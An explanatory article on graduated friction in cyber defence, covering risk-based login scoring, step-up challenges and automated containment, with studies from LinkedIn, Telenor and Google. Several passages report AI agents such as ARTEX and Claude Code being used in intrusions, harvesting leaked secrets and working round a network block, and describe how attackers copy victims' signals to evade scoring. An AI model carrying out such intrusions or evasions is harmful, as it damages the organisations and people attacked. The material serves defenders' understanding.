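# Graduated friction in automated cyber defence: from extra login challenges to isolation without human approval

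## What graduated friction is and why defences act before a person does

Graduated friction means responding to a suspected intrusion with restrictions that increase in steps as the evidence of an attack grows. For example, a company's sign-in service might receive an employee's correct password from a network she has never used. She may be travelling, or someone may have stolen the password. The service has about a second to allow the login, ask for more proof or refuse it, because the person logging in is waiting for a page to load. No analyst can investigate in that time, so software makes the decision.

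Asking for extra proof of identity at login is a mild restriction. If the login succeeds and the account then starts copying files it has never accessed before, the defence can slow the account or limit what it can reach, then cancel the session, then disable the account or disconnect the machine from the network. Practitioners call any restriction that stops a suspected attacker from going further *containment*. *Isolation* means cutting a machine or account off from everything except, usually, a management channel. Heavier restrictions stop more attacks but do more harm when the suspicion is wrong, which is why defences grade them. A login from an unfamiliar network is weak evidence of an attack, so it can justify a ten-second interruption but hardly a lockout that lasts all morning.

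"Graduated friction" is an informal term that no standard defines. Vendors and researchers mostly write about parts of the practice under other names: risk-based or adaptive authentication for logins, automated response for actions on accounts and machines, and autonomous cyber defence for systems that handle an attack from start to finish. These parts belong together because each requires deciding how much restriction a given level of suspicion justifies when nobody has time to approve it.

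### Identities, sessions and alerts

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation* determines what they may do. A hypothetical case in Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* shows the difference. A German manufacturer hires a software vendor to organise engineering drawings that belong to a customer in Japan. Overnight, the vendor's account reads thousands of files, all within its assignment, and then requests one drawing that belongs to another customer. A file service that enforces the limits of the assignment can refuse that request without working out whether the vendor made a mistake, lost its credentials or was running an AI agent. Graduated friction deals with requests that the permissions allow but the circumstances make doubtful.

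Proof of identity comes in *factors*: something a person knows, such as a password, has, such as a phone, or is, such as a fingerprint. *Step-up authentication* asks for further proof from someone who has already signed in or given a correct password. *Risk-based authentication* scores each login attempt and asks for further proof only when the score passes a threshold. After a successful login, the service issues a *session token*, a credential that lets its holder continue without logging in again, so a thief who copies the token may never see the login page.

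Programs such as backup jobs and web applications also have identities. They sign in through *service accounts*, using a stored secret instead of a password. Microsoft warns in its documentation, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), that anyone who obtains such a secret can blend in with the application's routine operations, and that the damage depends on the application's permissions. Step-up authentication designed for people does not work for service accounts, because a program cannot confirm a login by phone.

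Correct credentials are weaker evidence that a user is legitimate than they may seem. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the annual report of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces 88% of incidents at large organisations to four routes of entry. One is the misuse of valid accounts, and the others are phishing and the exploitation of public-facing applications and remote services.

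Any defence that acts on suspicion makes two kinds of error. It can treat a legitimate user or activity as an attack (a *false positive*) or let an attack pass (a *false negative*). Acting on weaker evidence produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

Traditionally, people catch these errors. Software raises an alert, and an analyst in the *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks, checks whether it is genuine. If it is, the analyst declares an incident, others review it, and somebody with authority over the affected systems carries out the response. Marcus Hutchins, the malware researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* that getting from alert to remedy can take days. In many organisations, he explains, the SOC does not control the response,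 so other departments join the discussion.

### What the word "AI" covers

People in this field use "AI" for mechanisms that have little in common. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as one that isolates a Windows machine if a program tries to copy stored password hashes out of its memory. A person wrote the condition and the response, and anyone with access can read them before the rule is triggered.

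A statistical or machine-learned model combines many signals, such as the network, the device and the hour, into a numerical score for how suspicious a login, session or action looks. Someone still has to choose the score thresholds and the restriction that each one triggers.

A language-model agent has much more freedom. Given an alert, it can choose which logs to query, read the results, form an account of what happened and pick an action, and it may take a different route the next time. The best-documented examples come from attack tools. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, but criminals and state-sponsored groups have also adopted it. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* describes its design. One agent breaks the operator's objective into goals that it can verify. A planner reads a graph of the assets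 and weaknesses found so far and gives short tasks to worker agents. The workers run real tools and add their discoveries to the graph, which triggers the planner again. A defensive agent would run a similar loop over alerts and logs, with containment as its output.

In 2026, deployed defences appear to use rules and scores for most decisions to restrict someone. Marcus Hutchins of MalwareTech notes that automatic quarantine is a default feature of nearly every endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which monitors individual machines for malicious behaviour. Security operations centres (SOCs) have used machine learning for more than a decade. They also use language-model agents, but mostly to sort and investigate alerts. Every SOC provider Hutchins knows of uses generative AI, and some sell agents in place of analysts, but many of these products leave remediation to someone else.

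David Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's NCSC, has warned that ideas about autonomous AI defence are too immature to rely on (Alexander Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). But the agency does see a role for AI in defence. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) holds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers but can do much to unlock its potential, and FutureScot reports that the agency is launching a "Cyber Shield" to build national defences on frontier models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) urge AI companies to work with defenders to develop and test tools for automated alert triage, which suggests that even this less dangerous use of AI is still some way from settled.

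### How fast intrusions move

The case for letting defences act without waiting for a person is that it saves time. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications (programs with permission to act in an organisation's cloud systems). The attackers' agents then used those applications to take further actions inside the victims' organisations.

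Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports an intrusion in which an agent found a leaked application secret in public code and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service as the application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was extracting data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for passwords and keys. Some of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the programming interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right version, without human help.

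The five-minute figure comes from a single case, and Infobae stresses that it is not an average of the incidents Microsoft analysed. Accounts differ on the tool used: Help Net Security places the intrusion in a campaign built on ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360 maintains that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general. A controlled test by GitGuardian, which sells protection against leaked secrets, makes the opening stage plausible. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and ran an ARTEX build on it. In every run where the agent investigated, it started looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine, even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials. The model declined to use what it found, so the test did not measure how long anything after discovery would take.

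Microsoft described another fast intrusion on 1 December, at an unnamed internet service provider. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* (2026) reports that the intruders were querying subscriber records seven minutes after the first detected activity, and within 13 minutes had placed remote-control scripts on three neighbouring servers. When a block stopped their outbound connections, they diagnosed it and found a way round within minutes. Microsoft did not claim that the operation ran without people, but it took the quick workaround as a strong sign of AI-assisted orchestration, because nobody could have scripted a response to an obstacle they did not foresee.

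These times have different starting points. In the GitHub case, the count starts when the search began, before the attacker had touched the victim, so the defenders had less than five minutes between the sign-in and the theft. The provider's seven minutes start at the first detected activity, and the intruders may have been inside for longer. According to an FBI alert on ARTEX, which Help Net Security also reports, some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

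The usual measure of an intrusion's speed is *breakout time*, the interval between an attacker's first foothold and the move to another machine or to higher privileges. MalwareTech cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike that put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. More than half of these intrusions may have been faster than the average, since a few slow ones can raise it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a Palo Alto Networks finding that data theft has also sped up, with the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 extracting data at four times the speed of a year earlier.

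Analysts are under pressure from the number of simultaneous intrusions as well as the speed of each one. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a campaign that used its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations at once. Anthropic labelled the campaign GTG-1002 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, AI agents carried out 80–90% of the operation. There is no breakout time for the campaign, but it suggests that a small team of operators can now keep many intrusions going in parallel, and alerts that arrive together have to wait for the same analysts.

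The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), dated 24 November, describes a wider trend but does not time the attacks. The agency had observed "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, Martin writes, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. It said the new frameworks work faster than unaided attackers, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little. It also found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, and judged that good practice could have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) similarly reports that six named groups have used the tool to "accelerate their existing workflows".

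### The objection that none of this calls for AI

Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, uses the same breakout figures but rejects security vendors' conclusion that only AI can stop attackers who now move at "machine speed". He argues that attacks have moved at machine speed for decades. The Morris worm of 1988 reached a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours, and SQL Slammer doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds in 2003. Language models are slower than such code. He estimates that at current speeds a frontier model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process attack data as long as his essay.

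He thinks vendors use the phrase for a narrow part of the attack. This is the work after the first foothold, when human operators collect credentials and move from machine to machine. A simple script could automate most of that work, but he suspects criminals have not bothered because they already succeed often enough by hand. Breakout times were also falling steadily before generative AI reached the mass market at the end of 2022, so the decline can be explained without AI.

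He also does not accept that a faster analyst would solve the problem, because the 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containment. If the remedy alone takes 30 minutes, it comes too late to stop an average human attacker, even if an AI triages the alert in a millisecond.

Hutchins, however, opposes waiting for approval. He would first limit what attackers gain from the theft by keeping credentials where malware cannot read them, giving each machine its own administrator password and blocking unnecessary connections between machines. For alerts that rarely turn out to be false, such as credential dumping, he wants defences to isolate the machine and lock the credentials immediately, leaving the investigation until afterwards. He reasons that an organisation can reconnect an isolated machine but cannot undo a ransomware attack on its whole network.

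Hutchins's claim that attackers have barely adopted AI is harder to maintain after the November reports, though the size of the shift remains uncertain. Infrawatch has counted 10,848 services running agentic attack frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, but Eurasia Review cautions that a count of visible consoles reveals little about how many were used maliciously. Anthropic's records lend Hutchins some support on the narrower point. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that, of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to write malware and only 6.5% to help with movement inside a compromised network. These figures cover only the users of its own models whom Anthropic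 caught, and the period ends before the rise that the NCSC describes.

He also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in only three of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. That result is from April 2026 and is weak evidence about later models. By December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was arguing that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models changes the risk calculus for every organisation.

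Timing data cannot show how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the records a defender collects, so a fast intrusion may be the work of an agent, a script or a practised criminal. The cause hardly matters to the decision to act without approval, because a process that takes hours or days to reach containment is too slow against any intruder who needs only 29 minutes. Hutchins and the vendors he criticises agree on that much. They disagree about what should make the decision, and the timing data supports neither language models nor their critics, because a rule or a score can already trigger a restriction within seconds. Much of the NCSC's advice against agentic attacks consists of friction that needs no agent: challenges that screen out bots, limits on the rate of requests, and throttled account creation.

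Hutchins's remedy depends on alerts that are almost never wrong. Malware that dumps credentials is easy to recognise, but an agent that signs in with a valid application secret may not be, at least at first, because each of its requests can look like something the application is allowed to do. Defenders then have to rely on many weaker clues. Cybersecurity360 reports that Microsoft considers the most reliable sign of ARTEX to be a burst of varied and abnormal requests from one source in a short time. A misconfigured but innocent program might produce something similar. Isolating every such source on sight would disrupt legitimate programs, but the theft could be finished before defenders are certain.

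## How a risk score decides whom to challenge

Clues that prove little on their own can together justify a challenge. After a user enters a correct password, a service with risk-based authentication records the network address, browser, device and time, and sometimes behaviour such as the interval since the last login. It compares these values with the user's past logins and with everyone else's, then calculates a risk score.

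Most of the information comes from the IP address and the *user agent string*. The IP address identifies the connection, and a service can use it to work out the network operator and the country. The user agent string is a line of text that gives the browser's name and version and the operating system. Services can also build a *fingerprint* of the device from details such as its screen dimensions and graphics processor. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, large services commonly combine fingerprint signals with behavioural features and limits on request rates.

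A much simpler defence is to challenge anyone who logs in from a new country. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) tested that rule on LinkedIn logins from the first half of 2015. The rule flagged 99% of the attempts in one botnet attack (an attack from a network of hijacked computers), but fewer than 7% of the account takeovers that had got past LinkedIn's existing defences. Those defences already checked the country, so most of the remaining takeovers were ones the rule could not catch.

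### The Freeman model

Freeman and colleagues proposed a score based on a *likelihood ratio*: how probable the details of a login would be if it were an attack, divided by how probable they would be if it were legitimate. If a service knew both probabilities exactly, no other test could catch more attacks at the same rate of false positives. In practice it has to estimate them from its login records. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, a study of a login service run by the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, give the model in this form:

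$$S_u(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{d} \frac{p(x^k)}{p(x^k \mid u, \text{legitimate})}\right) \times \frac{p(u \mid \text{attack})}{p(u \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Here *u* is the user and *x*¹ to *x*ᵈ are the observed values, such as the network and browser. *p(xᵏ)* is the share of all logins on the service that had the value, and *p(xᵏ | u, legitimate)* is the share of this user's own logins that had it. The ratio of the first share to the second is small when a value is usual for her and rare for everyone else. A match on an obscure network that she uses every day is therefore strong evidence that she is logging in, while a match on a popular browser is weak evidence because an attacker could easily have the same one.

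The last fraction depends only on the user. Its numerator is the probability that an attack, if there is one, targets her. Without attack data, Wiefling and colleagues treated all users as equally likely targets and set this probability to one divided by the number of users. The denominator is her share of all legitimate logins. The fraction is then 1 for a user who logs in as often as the average, and 10 for someone who logs in a tenth as often. Infrequent users therefore start with a higher score before the service checks their network or browser.

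Two simplifications make the score practical to compute. First, the model multiplies the ratios as if the features were independent. Freeman and colleagues point out that they are not fully independent, since mobile browsers appear more often on phone carriers' networks. Second, the model treats the attacker's network and browser as unrelated to the victim's. This is reasonable for an attacker working through a list of leaked passwords, but not for one who has studied the victim.

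In an invented example, a user's usual network accounts for 0.001 of all logins on the service and 0.95 of her own, so the network ratio is 0.001 / 0.95, or about 0.00105. One day she logs in from a network that she has never used and that accounts for 0.02 of all logins. The service assigns the new network a personal frequency of 0.01, so the ratio is now 0.02 / 0.01, or 2. Her browser and the user term have not changed, so the whole score rises by the same factor as the network ratio, about 1,900.

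If the unchanged terms multiply to one third, her score rises from about 0.00035 to 0.67. With a threshold of 0.1, the service would allow the first login and challenge the second. The score can exceed 1 and is not a probability of attack. Operators can interpret it only by comparing it with the scores of other logins on the same service. Freeman and colleagues also describe a version with two thresholds, in which the service challenges logins that score between them and blocks those above the upper one.

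### Values the service has never seen

In the example, the user's personal frequency for the network is 0.01, even though she had never logged in from it. Her true count is zero, and dividing by zero would leave the score undefined. *Smoothing* avoids this by moving a little probability from the values in the record to values that have not yet appeared.

In an example from Freeman and colleagues, a service has recorded nine logins, each from a different address. Without smoothing, each known address has a probability of 1/9 and any new address has a probability of zero. Smoothing that allows for three more addresses gives each of the twelve a probability of 1/12.

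This would make an address from the user's own provider as surprising as one from another continent, so the LinkedIn system groups addresses by provider and country. If three of the nine logins came from one provider, a new address from that provider gets a probability of 1/12, while one from a provider seen only once gets 1/18. The system can use the most specific level it has data for or take a weighted average of all levels. It groups browsers in the same way, so a new version of a familiar browser counts as a smaller change than a new operating system.

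The amount of probability reserved for unseen addresses greatly affects how many attacks the score detects. Freeman and colleagues first assumed one unseen address for each provider, with similar allowances for new providers and countries. In their illustration, this made a login from a new country half as probable as one from the user's most common provider, which they considered far too lenient. They then assumed that each group contained as many unseen addresses as seen ones. With the threshold set to challenge 10% of legitimate logins, the share of attacks detected rose from 43% to 88%.

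At the same setting, the best version detected 44% of attacks from the IP address alone, 47% from the user agent alone and 75% from both. Detection rose to 89% when the researchers weighted the two using known takeovers. This included 95% of the botnet's attempts and 77% of the takeovers that had got past LinkedIn's defences. The country rule detected only 7% of attacks, but it also flagged only 3.7% of legitimate logins, so part of the improvement came from challenging more people.

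### What the Telenor study measured

The LinkedIn test used about 300,000 legitimate logins. Wiefling and colleagues had 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million Telenor users between February 2020 and February 2021, of which 12.5 million succeeded. Telenor's security team had identified 87 of the successful logins as account takeovers. The researchers set the threshold to catch a chosen share of attacks, then replayed the legitimate logins in order and counted how many would have led to a challenge. They counted an attack as blocked when its score crossed the threshold, although the attacker could still pass the challenge.

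The researchers tested four kinds of attacker, all of whom had the correct password. The *naive* attacker logs in from IP addresses around the world. The *VPN* attacker appears to be in the victim's country, for example by using a virtual private network, and uses a popular browser. The *targeted* attacker also knows the victim's location, device and browser. They replayed the 87 real takeovers to represent the *very targeted* attacker.

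An earlier, smaller study by the same group, *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021), analysed 9,555 logins by 780 users of an e-learning site for medical students. The table gives both studies' results for users with twelve earlier logins. Each figure is the median number of logins per challenge, so a higher figure means less friction.

| Share of attacks blocked | Telenor, naive | Telenor, VPN | Telenor, targeted | E-learning site, targeted |
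|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 95% | 12 | 6 | 6 | no challenge |
| 90% | no challenge | 12 | 12 | no challenge |

The blocking rates for the e-learning site are approximate, because its scores did not allow exactly the same settings. Wiefling and colleagues conclude that the two services behave similarly, and both do issue fewer challenges as a user's history grows. But at most of the settings, Telenor's users would have faced two to three times as many challenges as the e-learning site's users. The studies also simulated the targeted attacker differently, as the earlier one took network and browser details from other students and the Telenor study took them from failed login attempts.

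The 87 real takeovers were harder to catch. A threshold that flagged 78% of them would have challenged legitimate users at every sixth login. Flagging 90% would have required a challenge at every login, which removes the advantage over a system that always asks for a second factor. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 87 cases.

Wiefling and colleagues conclude that the system rarely asks for further proof even when it blocks more than 99% of targeted attackers. "Rarely" seems generous for most of Telenor's customers. They logged in 3.8 times on average, and at that setting a user with four earlier logins would have faced a challenge at every second login. That is an improvement for someone used to entering a code every time, but it is hardly rare.

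People who log in less often are challenged at a larger share of their logins. With the threshold set to block 99% of VPN and targeted attackers, the typical daily user would have faced a challenge at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often would have faced one almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues attribute this to changes between visits, such as a browser update or a new address. The user term of the formula also raises the scores of people who log in rarely. To give people who logged in less than once a month an experience similar to daily users', Telenor would have had to lower the blocking rate for targeted attackers from 99.5% to 97%.

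The calculation also has to finish while the user waits. Searching all 12.5 million successful logins for every score took about 5.6 seconds. The researchers cut this to 0.2 seconds by replacing the search with a hash table, which keeps a running count for each network, browser and user that the service can look up directly. Without this change, many people logging in at once could have overloaded the system much as a denial-of-service attack would.

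Deleting old records protects privacy but leads to more challenges. Three months of history was enough against naive attackers, who accounted for 97% of the attacks identified at Telenor. Wiefling and colleagues recommend keeping six to twelve months of history against targeted attackers.

### Whether data about past attacks helps

The Freeman model lets a service use evidence of earlier attacks in two ways. The service can raise the risk score of users whom attackers often target, and of networks or browsers that attackers often use. Wiefling and colleagues tried both, using failed login attempts as the evidence, and advise using such data with caution or not at all.

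Information about targeted users helped against the 87 real takeovers at most settings, probably because attackers had already tried those accounts. It reduced protection against the other three kinds of attacker because it lowered the risk scores of attacks on people who had not been attacked before. Adding information about networks and browsers led to more challenges for legitimate users at every level of protection, probably because attackers tend to choose popular browsers, so the system gave higher risk scores to the many legitimate users who also used them.

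LinkedIn had better results. Its reputation scores, which rate addresses and browsers by how likely they are to be abusive, raised detection of real takeovers from 60% to 77% with 10% of legitimate logins challenged. But detection of the botnet fell from 99% to 95%, because LinkedIn had not rated the botnet's addresses or browsers as especially abusive.

The difference may arise because a reputation system can draw on many kinds of abuse across a site, while a count of failed logins also includes customers who mistype their passwords. Telenor's result is therefore a good reason not to add failed logins directly to the score, but weaker evidence against reputation data in general.

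### Newer evaluations and commercial engines

Both Wiefling studies describe logins from 2018 to 2021, before attackers had the agentic tools described earlier, and public tests on more recent data are scarce. Sasikumar and Nagarajan (2026), in *A hybrid machine learning and explainable AI framework for optimizing risk-based authentication*, evaluated a newer method on a synthetic dataset that imitates Telenor's. They averaged the predictions of three machine-learning classifiers and sorted the results into low, medium and high risk. They report 97.77% accuracy on a sample of two million logins.

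Accuracy is a poor measure here. So few logins in Telenor's original data were known takeovers that a classifier that approved every login would have been more than 99.99% accurate. How often the system challenges or denies logins is more informative. Of 400,000 test logins, it sent 48,849 (12%) for extra checks and denied 1,228. Accuracy also dropped to 79.9% on a sample of four million before recovering on larger samples, which Sasikumar and Nagarajan attribute to differences in the mix of data.

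They also report that a final adjustment of the thresholds reduced unnecessary checks, but their tables give different figures for the number of checks before it. One gives 49,106 and another gives 48,132. If the second is right, the number of checks increased. The adjustment rewarded thresholds for reproducing the system's earlier decisions, so it could not show that the new decisions were safer.

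Newer methods do not always beat the 2016 model either. Wiefling and colleagues tried several machine-learning techniques for spotting outliers and rejected them for Telenor. Most needed more history than a typical user had, and they handled categories such as browser names poorly. They could only label a previously unseen browser "unknown", which made it look too similar to familiar ones.

Companies that sell risk engines say more about the inputs than about how the engines calculate risk. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection scores sign-ins to organisations' accounts. According to its documentation, it rates the risk of a single sign-in separately from the risk that someone has taken over the account, and grades each as low, medium or high. The documentation lists properties that the engine compares with past sign-ins, including the IP address, location, device and browser, and describes a learning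 period for new users, but does not explain how the engine calculates a risk level. Okta, another identity provider, also documents low, medium and high risk, along with checks for new devices, new locations and implausibly fast travel. Google tells its customers that a suspicious sign-in can lead to a challenge, but not how it decides that a sign-in is suspicious.

Outsiders therefore have to infer the rest by creating accounts, varying the circumstances of a login and watching what happens. *Is This Really You?*, one such study, confirms that services with risk-based logins do not disclose their procedures. Based on earlier observations, Wiefling and colleagues believe that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn used something like the Freeman model and probably still do. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (Makowski and Pöhn, 2023) retested Google, Amazon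 and Facebook and found that several of its test cases rarely triggered a check. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a login received a low score or the service had set a high threshold.

Vendors have a reason for secrecy, since an attacker who knows which signals matter knows what to copy. Freeman and colleagues argue that secrecy offers little protection, because attackers can reconstruct much of a classifier by querying it repeatedly. They also argue that without public testing, defenders may never hear of weaknesses that attackers have found.

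### New users, travellers and shared networks

A risk score based on past logins is of little use for a user who has none. Freeman and colleagues excluded accounts without earlier logins from their test because the model could not protect them. In a study at Telenor, a user needed about eight earlier logins before the system could block 99.5% of targeted attackers while challenging fewer than half of the user's own logins. Half of the users logged in at most twice during the study.

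One remedy is to let the threshold depend on the length of the user's login history. Wiefling and colleagues noticed that scores fall as a history grows, for legitimate users and attackers alike, so they tried a threshold that starts high and falls with the scores. It blocked about 99.5% of targeted attackers while challenging the typical user at no more than half of her logins, even when her history was short. But the results depended heavily on which logins the researchers used to set the threshold, and with some samples the blocking rate fell as low as 86%. *F-RBA* (2024) instead uses federated learning, in which separate systems train a shared model without pooling their users' raw data, so that a new user can benefit from patterns learned elsewhere. Its developers report that it detected more suspicious logins than conventional anomaly detectors did.

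Travellers have a login history, but their logins from abroad may not match it, because a trip changes the network and the country together, and often the hour of login as well. The formula multiplies its ratios as if they were independent, so it can count the same trip several times. VPNs cause a similar problem without any travel, since an employee who turns one on for privacy can look like the VPN attacker in the Telenor study.

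On shared networks, the error is usually in the opposite direction. Suppose half of all logins to a company's service come from the office network, and the invented user from before makes 95% of her logins there. The ratio for her usual network is now 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, instead of 0.00105. Moving to the same new network as before now raises her score less than fourfold, instead of 1,900-fold. Knowing that a login came from the office network reveals almost nothing about which employee made it, so an attacker already inside that network looks much like any of them.

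Shared connections can also make innocent people look suspicious. Wiefling and colleagues give the example of rural Myanmar, where many people rely on staff at mobile phone shops to set up their online accounts. Accounts for many different people then come from one connection, which elsewhere might suggest fraud. The researchers recommend adapting the system to local habits and caution that their own results represent one country and one type of service.

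### Attackers who copy the victim

The most serious weakness comes from the assumption that attackers choose their network and browser without regard to the victim. Freeman and colleagues tested their system against attackers who imitated the victim to varying degrees. When it challenged 1% of legitimate logins, the system caught 99% of attackers who had only the password and used a simple script. When it challenged 10%, it caught 99% of attackers who connected through the victim's country, but only 74% of those who also copied the victim's user agent string, which they could get by luring the victim to a fake login page.

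Without LinkedIn's reputation scores, detection fell to 19%. The simulation probably exaggerates the scores' value, because the researchers picked the attackers' addresses in proportion to LinkedIn's own risk ratings. For an attacker with a clean address, the detection rate would be closer to 19%. The real takeovers, where detection dropped only from 77% to 60% without the scores, may be a better guide to what reputation data adds.

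Some signals are easier to copy than others. Anyone can easily change a user agent string, while connecting through the victim's own internet provider may require access to a hijacked computer on that network. The time between logins is harder to imitate because a single visit to a fake page does not reveal it. But Freeman and colleagues found that this interval hardly distinguished attacks from legitimate logins in LinkedIn's data, so a signal that is hard to copy is not necessarily useful.

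More recent research looks for signals that are both. Guri and Fibert (2025), in *Browser Fingerprinting Using WebAssembly*, time small tasks in WebAssembly, a format that lets web pages run compiled code. They use slight differences between browsers to tell Chrome from Edge even when the user agent string is false, and report an error rate below 1%. This exposes an attacker who lies about his browser, but he can avoid this by installing the one the victim uses. *CPU-Auth* (2026) describes a hardware fingerprint that a web page can take without special privileges. The fingerprint could in principle separate two machines running the same browser, and the paper proposes it as one factor among several, not as a standalone login method.

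Distance is also hard to fake. A server can send a small packet to the user's device and measure how long the reply takes. Only a device near the server can reply very quickly, so a slow reply from an address that appears local suggests that someone is relaying the connection from elsewhere. Wiefling and colleagues found that this *round-trip time* differed between some countries, and even between some Norwegian counties. When they used it in place of the full IP address, it separated attackers from legitimate users almost as well. Telenor took only one measurement per login, over mobile connections, so a service that takes several might do better.

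An attacker needs a device in the right area to defeat this check, and some criminals have one. Wiefling and colleagues cite research from 2020 on a criminal operation that used malware-infected devices to get past risk-based logins. They expect round-trip time to expose this operation, because the criminals relayed their traffic through those devices and each relay adds a delay. If the malware itself logs in from the victim's computer, there is no relay to detect. The network, browser, hardware and distance are all hers, so in the invented example the attacker's score would be 0.00035, the same as her own on an ordinary day.

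## What extra login challenges stop, and whom they lock out

An attacker who works from the victim's computer may never see a challenge. Other attackers' logins will have risk scores high enough to trigger one, and the service then needs a test that the account's owner can pass and the attacker cannot. At Google in 2018, a prompt on the owner's phone stopped 99% of phishing-based attempts, while a question about where the owner had last logged in stopped only 10%.

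*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) compared fourteen challenges using more than 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million challenges shown to legitimate users. The study is dated because attackers have since acquired better tools, but it measured both the attacks that challenges stopped and the account owners they turned away.

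### What a challenge can prove

Doerfler and colleagues sort the fourteen challenges into four classes. *Device-based* challenges test whether the person has a particular phone or security key (a small hardware device that proves its presence cryptographically). The phone may receive a code by text message, generate one in an app or in its settings, or prompt the owner to confirm the login. *Delegation-based* challenges rely on another provider. Google emails a code to a backup address, and anyone who can open that mailbox passes.

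*Knowledge-based* challenges require the user to supply something the account owner should remember, such as the answer to a security question, the phone number on file or the place of the last login. *Resource-based* challenges accept a code sent to any phone or email address, so they don't verify identity. They make attacks more expensive, since someone trying to break into a million accounts would need many phone numbers. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, are also resource-based.

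Google's risk engine chose the strongest challenge that the real owner should be able to pass. If a phone attached to the account still seemed to be in use, the engine allowed only device-based challenges. Without a device, it fell back on the backup email, then on knowledge-based challenges, then on resource-based ones. Knowing the victim's phone number did not help a thief if the victim had registered the phone itself, because the engine would not ask for the number.

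Google did not offer a weaker class of challenge to users who failed a stronger one, because an attacker could then have failed the phone prompt on purpose to reach the question about the last login. As a result, some owners who had lost their phones could not get in until they were back on a device or network that Google recognised.

### How Google sampled attackers and owners

The researchers, five from Google and two from New York University, matched records of stolen credentials against Google logins from 23 February to 31 May 2018. To study bots, they used 300,000 login attempts on accounts with a normal history. Google's detection system had flagged every attempt, and each had led to a challenge.

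For phishing, the researchers started with 400,000 accounts whose valid passwords phishers had stolen that spring. Only about a fifth of them showed any new sign-ins. They looked for groups of sign-ins that shared tools or other resources, which gave them 81,450 probable hijacking attempts and 50,867 challenges. They checked 100 bot sessions and 100 phishing sessions by hand, and all 200 were hijackings. The sample of targeted attacks was much smaller, with 453 challenges on 214 accounts.

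They also drew four samples of 300,000 challenges shown to legitimate users. One came from an experiment in summer 2017, in which Google challenged random people on familiar devices, whom it would normally have let in without a challenge. To avoid locking anyone out, it showed a "Skip" button after five seconds and admitted people whatever they answered. Another sample consisted of real challenges to people who were on unfamiliar devices and networks but showed no other sign of being attackers. The other two covered account recovery and users of two-factor authentication, who routinely have to provide a second factor.

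The table gives the results for nine of the challenges. A dash means that the study had too few cases or gave no figure.

| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishing-based attacks stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Owners passing, familiar device | Owners passing, unfamiliar device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 35% | 38% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 45% | 62% |
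| Code from phone settings | 100% | 100% | – | 13% | 9% |
| Code to backup email | 100% | 92% | – | 22% | 5% |
| Security question | – | 93% | – | 37% | 48% |
| Backup email address on file | 73% | 68% | 79% | 48% | 66% |
| Phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% | 64% | 65% |
| Place of last login | 100% | 10% | – | 62% | 77% |
| Code to any phone | 100% | 45% | – | 43% | 42% |

### What stopped the attackers

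Phishers passed 4% of text-message challenges but only 1% of phone prompts. Doerfler and colleagues think this is because the prompt showed the device type, operating system and location of whoever was trying to log in. A victim in Leeds could see that the login came from another continent and refuse it, while a text message contained only a code. Text codes can also remain valid for hours, which gives an attacker more time to use them.

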